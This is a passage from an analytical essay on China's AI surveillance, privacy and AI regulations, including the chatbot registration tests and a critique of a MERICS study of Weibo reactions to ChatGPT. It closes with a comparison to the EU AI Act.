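Chinese state media prefer to measure the system by its results. Ji Jing (2026), in *AI-empowered safety*, writes that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and names AI as a main reason that China is getting safer. A fall over one year can't establish that, because crime rises and falls for many reasons and the number of cases also depends on which ones the police decide to open.

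A state can be both fearful and capable. Drinhausen and Lee themselves conclude that China is building a "resource-intensive but effective" system of social control. Fear explains whom the state watches better than it explains how well the state watches them. According to an essay listed by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, AI can reduce the Party's reliance on police officers, but people will probably remain unpredictable, especially when officials' blunders cause hardship. The lockdown protests fit that argument well. The government's own policy angered the protesters, though surveillance helped the authorities find them afterward.

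### Privacy laws with room for the state

In a 2019 survey cited in the chapter, more than 77 percent of internet users in China said that excessive data collection or leaks had affected them. New privacy rules were on the way, and Drinhausen and Lee expected them to apply mainly to private companies. They expected state bodies to face higher standards than before but looser limits than companies, with broad exemptions for national and public security. The forecast was correct, but it wasn't very risky because drafts of the main privacy law were already public.

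China's Data Security Law, translated by DigiChina as *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), took effect in September 2021. Article 38 requires state bodies to collect data only within their legal duties and to keep personal information confidential. Article 35 requires organizations and individuals to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must go through "strict approval procedures", but the article doesn't require a court's permission. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan under Article 48. If a state body neglects its data security duties, Article 49 provides only for sanctions against the officials responsible.

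The Personal Information Protection Law followed in November. In DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), Article 33 applies the law to state bodies, and Article 34 forbids them to go beyond what their duties require. Article 13, however, lets anyone handle a person's data without consent when a legal duty makes it necessary, and state bodies have far more such duties than companies do. Article 35 lets a state body collect data without telling people if telling them would interfere with its work. Article 45 removes the right to see the data in the same situation, so someone whom the police are secretly tracking can't find out by asking.

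The penalties for companies and state bodies differ even more. Under Article 66, a company that seriously breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its annual revenue. Under Article 68, a state body is ordered to correct the problem, and the officials responsible face sanctions.

Germany, like China, generally spares public bodies from fines, since such a fine mostly moves public money from one account to another. But Germans can turn to an independent data protection authority and independent courts. In China, a higher office or a regulator corrects violations, and both belong to the same party-state that may have wanted the data collected.

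### The 2025 rules on facial recognition

Drinhausen and Lee also mentioned upcoming limits on facial recognition, which took four more years. The CAC published a draft in August 2023, and the final rules took effect on June 1, 2025. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) explains that the CAC changed the draft partly to avoid restricting the technology too much.

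The rules still give people useful protection against businesses. Article 10 of the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025, translated by CSET) bars an organization from making a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would work as well. Anyone storing the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days. Article 13 prohibits facial recognition devices in hotel rooms, public restrooms and changing rooms, with no exception for the police.

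In other public places, the same article allows the devices if they are necessary for public security and marked with a sign. That should stop a shop from scanning its customers for marketing. It limits the police much less, because they can say that almost any camera serves public security. The ministry in charge of the police issued the rules with the CAC and helps enforce them. Other national rules also override the provisions on alternatives to face scans and on keeping face data inside the device where they differ.

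Article 2 of the facial recognition rules exempts facial data used for research or for training algorithms. A company training an algorithm to improve police cameras therefore doesn't have to follow the rules during training, though the Personal Information Protection Law still applies to the data.

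## Rules for algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates one kind of product at a time, starting with recommendation algorithms and moving on to deepfakes and chatbots. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes China as the first country with detailed, binding rules of this kind.

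### Feeds and fakes

The first set of rules took effect on March 1, 2022, and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses or ranks what a user sees. *China's approach to regulating recommendation algorithms* lists search filters, social media, online shops and platforms that assign gig work among the services affected.

The rules let users switch off personalized recommendations and, according to MERICS's *China's dynamic zero strategy + Kazakhstan + Algorithm rules*, view and disable the keywords a company uses to profile them. Shops may not use algorithms to charge some customers more than others for the same thing. Delivery platforms must protect couriers' pay and rest when software assigns the orders. Sheehan traces this duty partly to a Chinese magazine's 2020 investigation, which reported that couriers were running red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm.

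The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) also require platforms to promote "mainstream values" in prominent places, such as the home page and the list of trending searches. Users can't turn this content off, even though they can turn off the company's own recommendations.

Rules on "deep synthesis" followed on January 10, 2023. This Chinese legal term covers making or altering text, images, sound or video by algorithm, including deepfakes. A face-swapping app that became a sensation in 2019 had alarmed regulators. Providers must check users' real identities, and an app that edits someone's face or voice must tell its users to get that person's consent. Realistic fakes need a visible label. Huang and Curl, in *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, also point to a required database of undesirable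 inputs and to special provisions on "objects and scenes" that could harm national security.

### The chatbot draft and what became of it

Officials signed the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those rules already covered generated text, but the CAC evidently thought chatbots needed further regulation. It published draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023. The public had until May 10 to comment, according to Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*.

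The draft's most demanding requirement was that generated content be true and accurate (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). No chatbot could meet this requirement, because a language model produces text that is likely to follow from the text before it, and some of that text will be false however carefully the company trains the model. A company would have had to either not offer a chatbot or hope that the CAC would overlook the mistakes.

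The final version, the Interim Measures of July 2023, differs from the draft in several ways:

| | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve it |
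| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain the model, with no fixed deadline |
| AI not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None of their own |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Essentially unchanged |

The revised rules require only an effort to get the right result, except on politics, where the right result is still mandatory. The drafters also added articles that encourage innovation and the sharing of computing power.

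### How a company gets a chatbot approved

The 2022 algorithm rules created a registry that the later rules also use. It covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, a phrase vague enough to include almost any popular app. A company must file online within ten working days of launch, giving the service's name, the algorithm's type and purpose, and a report assessing its own security risks. If the filing is complete, the CAC has 30 working days to register the algorithm and publish a number, which the company must display on its site or app. The public can read a short description of the algorithm, but the regulator does not publish the full self-assessment.

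Chatbots go through a second and much tougher procedure. Companies must register them before releasing them to the public, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a paper by the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

The company first tests the chatbot against the February 2024 technical document with the 31 risks. Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent have to be free of those risks. They also compile a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. CEIAS thinks these secret libraries most likely include Tiananmen, Xinjiang and the names of top leaders.

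The company then tests the chatbot's answers. It writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. Another 500 questions, including some about China's political system and history, are ones the chatbot should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is tested on. The chatbot therefore has to discuss politics in an acceptable way rather than avoid the subject altogether.

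The company sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests before passing the file to Beijing. By November 2025, according to CEIAS, 611 generative AI services had completed registration. Another 306 apps had registered, typically ones built on an already approved model. A recommended national standard has since largely taken over the test requirements.

Chinese chatbots behave much as the registration tests would suggest. Euronews (2026) reported on a study in *PNAS Nexus* that compared Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, with foreign ones on more than 100 questions about state politics. The Chinese models often refused, deflected or gave the government's position on subjects such as Taiwan and well-known democracy activists. The registration test is probably only part of the reason, because a model trained on the Chinese internet also learns from text that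 has already been censored.

### What Drinhausen and her colleagues made of the draft

Drinhausen, Kristin Shi-Kupfer and Sophie Reiß wrote about ChatGPT in June 2023, between the draft and the final rules. Their study is part of *Parteistaatliche Ambitionen treffen auf politische und soziale Herausforderungen* (2023), a German-language China Spektrum report from MERICS. The German edition names no authors, but MERICS credits all three in its list of publications.

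They call the draft internationally leading in trying to regulate the new technology and forbid false information. They also see in it Beijing's political "Kontrollreflex" (reflex for control), because content had to fit socialist values and could not undermine state power. Developers in China, they write, must meet the government's political requirements as well as the technical ones.

The first judgment was soon out of date, because five weeks after the report came out the CAC dropped the strict duty of accuracy, which accounted for much of the draft's ambition on false information. The report's introduction also treats the draft as already adopted, though the chapter on ChatGPT correctly calls it a draft. The second judgment has held up much better, because the revision left the political requirements almost unchanged and the 2024 tests set pass marks for meeting them.

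Most of the chapter is about public reaction to ChatGPT. The researchers collected 530 comments from Weibo and classified about 32 percent as optimistic, 15 percent as mainly worried and 53 percent as neutral. The optimists hoped for economic growth and scientific breakthroughs. One worried user thought that ChatGPT would make it even harder for humanities graduates to find decent jobs, and another compared it to a middle-aged man who considers himself a sage.

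The comments date from December 9, 2022 to March 13, 2023, so none can be a reaction to the April draft. They don't show whether Chinese users wanted stricter or looser rules.

### Why the 530 comments can't measure opinion

The researchers also looked at posts that Weibo had removed, using FreeWeibo, a site that preserves censored posts. Criticism of China's weak innovation made up 22 percent of the removed posts, and politically sensitive questions to ChatGPT made up 19 percent. A popular question was whether Xi Jinping is a dictator. ChatGPT at first clearly answered yes but later gave ambivalent answers, and the researchers don't know why.

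Weibo also removed some posts about unemployment and loneliness as possible effects of ChatGPT. Those posts would have counted as worried, so their removal is a serious problem for the headline result. The sample contains roughly 170 optimistic comments and 80 worried ones. If censorship kept just 100 worried comments out of the sample, the two groups would have been about the same size without it.

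The bias could also run the other way, because Weibo deleted tutorials on getting around the ban on ChatGPT, and people who write tutorials are presumably keen on the product. Nobody outside Weibo can say which effect is larger. The sample is also limited because the researchers took it from Weibo's "hot" posts, and because people needed a VPN, a tool for getting past China's internet blocks, to try ChatGPT.

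The chapter partly acknowledges this by referring to "publicly visible" posts and admitting that the degree of censorship can't be determined exactly. It still concludes that Chinese internet users are rather pragmatic about ChatGPT, and its heading claims that their positive reactions put the government under pressure. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that many people could say hopeful things about an American chatbot on Weibo and that some also expressed worries.

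The deleted posts are arguably the more useful half of the study. They are decent evidence of what the censors disliked, though poor evidence of public opinion. In early 2023, the censors seem to have disliked talk of China falling behind at least as much as rude questions about Xi. In *China's fragile online spaces for debate*, Drinhausen, Wen and colleagues (2025) likewise treat censorship as a sign of which policy problems worry the leadership.

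Outside these co-authored China Spektrum reports, Drinhausen appears to have made no statement, in English or German, on the algorithm rules, AI safety, a national AI law or the EU's AI Act. Rebecca Arcesati wrote the MERICS comment on the 2022 algorithm rules. Arcesati thought the rules revealed the Party's growing grip on society better than the "much-hyped" Social Credit System did, and that European regulators could borrow from the parts on consumers and workers.

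### Control, industry or the public?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang does not think the government reaches for control by "reflex", without much thought for anything else. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zhang argues that China's AI rules do little to protect the public and mainly help the industry. In Zhang's view, the Interim Measures signalled to companies and investors that Beijing wanted AI to grow, after years of punishing technology firms. Zhang warns that such leniency could let dangers build up until there is an accident.

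The revision of the draft supports Zhang's view. Nearly every change made the rules easier on companies, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China was prioritizing economic stimulus at the time. Weak enforcement also supports Zhang's view. Drinhausen and colleagues list a November 2024 CAC campaign against "typical algorithm issues" on platforms, including price discrimination and unfair treatment of couriers. The algorithm rules had addressed both more than two and a half years earlier, so the CAC would hardly have needed a campaign if companies had obeyed them.

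But Zhang's argument explains the political requirements less well. Thousands of test questions and a secret keyword library are expensive, and they make a chatbot less useful. A government that cared only about growth would have dropped them along with the duty of accuracy. China's government kept them because they matter more to the Party than factual errors on subjects such as cooking or chemistry.

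Sheehan's account fits the evidence best. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he treats control of information as a central goal of all the rules but not the only one, and points to the provisions on workers, prices and labels. He also counts helping Chinese companies to lead in AI among the government's aims. The government has compromised more on some aims than on others. When the industry complained in 2023, it relaxed the accuracy requirements but kept the political ones.

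Protecting the public is probably the weakest of these aims, but it is a real one. FES's *China’s Regulations on Algorithms* (2023), a briefing from a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, expected the rules to help platform workers by making companies explain how their software manages people. The later campaign suggests this help came slowly. Drinhausen's later work is close to Sheehan on this point. The 2025 report says that in internet regulation generally, legal and political concerns "often coexist", and it describes clean-up campaigns that both tackle scams and silence unwelcome voices.

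### Where the rules stand in late 2026

China came close to writing a general AI law but seems to have decided against it. The State Council put a draft law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment reports that leaders, newly confident after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, promised to create and improve AI laws. By late 2026, China still had no general AI law.

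Chinese scholars have drafted their own versions of an AI law. A 2023 model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would have required permits for uses on a "negative list" of risky AI and set up a national AI authority. The best argument for such a law is that its higher legal rank would let it create heavy penalties, which a ministry's measures can't do, and bind other parts of the state, which they do poorly. Opponents worry that a law would fix in place rules for a technology that changes every few months, while the CAC can issue new measures whenever a new product concerns it.

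For now, the second view prevails. Rules requiring visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its article on AI promises state support for research, training data and computing power, as well as better ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks. The article adds almost no new obligations for chatbot companies, but it gives regulators a firmer legal basis for future measures.

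Chinese regulators issued the next set of rules in April 2026, for chatbots that act like people. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, describes the products that prompted this debate as AI companions built for personalized and emotionally intense conversation. The CAC's draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users after two hours that they were talking to a machine, and to bring in a human when someone mentioned suicide. Children would have needed a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion. European parents would understand the concerns behind these provisions, but the draft also repeated the ban on content that endangers national security.

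### How this compares with the EU AI Act

The European Union has passed a general AI law, a step China has put off. The AI Act sorts systems by risk, whatever the product. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. China's rules focus on what a service shows to the public. A Chinese company that uses AI only to sort job applications falls outside the Interim Measures, while a harmless chatbot for writing poems has to pass the political test.

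Chinese and EU rules both require labels on deepfakes. In an interview with Sandvall, Pomortseva and Kämpe (2026), Tom Abram discusses labeling and technical safety as areas where the EU and China could converge. Europe also regulates recommendation algorithms, but mostly through a different law, the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, as a similar Chinese rule already did.

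The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, and China's 2022 algorithm rules also require an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on a user. But a European can take a dispute to an independent court, while a Chinese user complains to the company or to the CAC, which also decides what the algorithm should promote. The European right also applies to decisions made by public offices.

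China's rules and the EU's AI Act differ most in how they treat the state. The AI Act covers public authorities as well as companies, and many of the uses it classes as high-risk are government ones, such as policing and border control. It generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. But it has a large exemption for AI used only for military or national security purposes, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the duties for high-risk uses by up to 16 months.

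China's AI rules mostly bind companies on behalf of the state. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* criticizes this approach and warns that it spreads abroad, since a foreign developer who adapts a Chinese model may unintentionally keep its political settings. Within China, the Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public, so a police bureau that uses DeepSeek to predict who might cause trouble doesn't have to register or pass a test.
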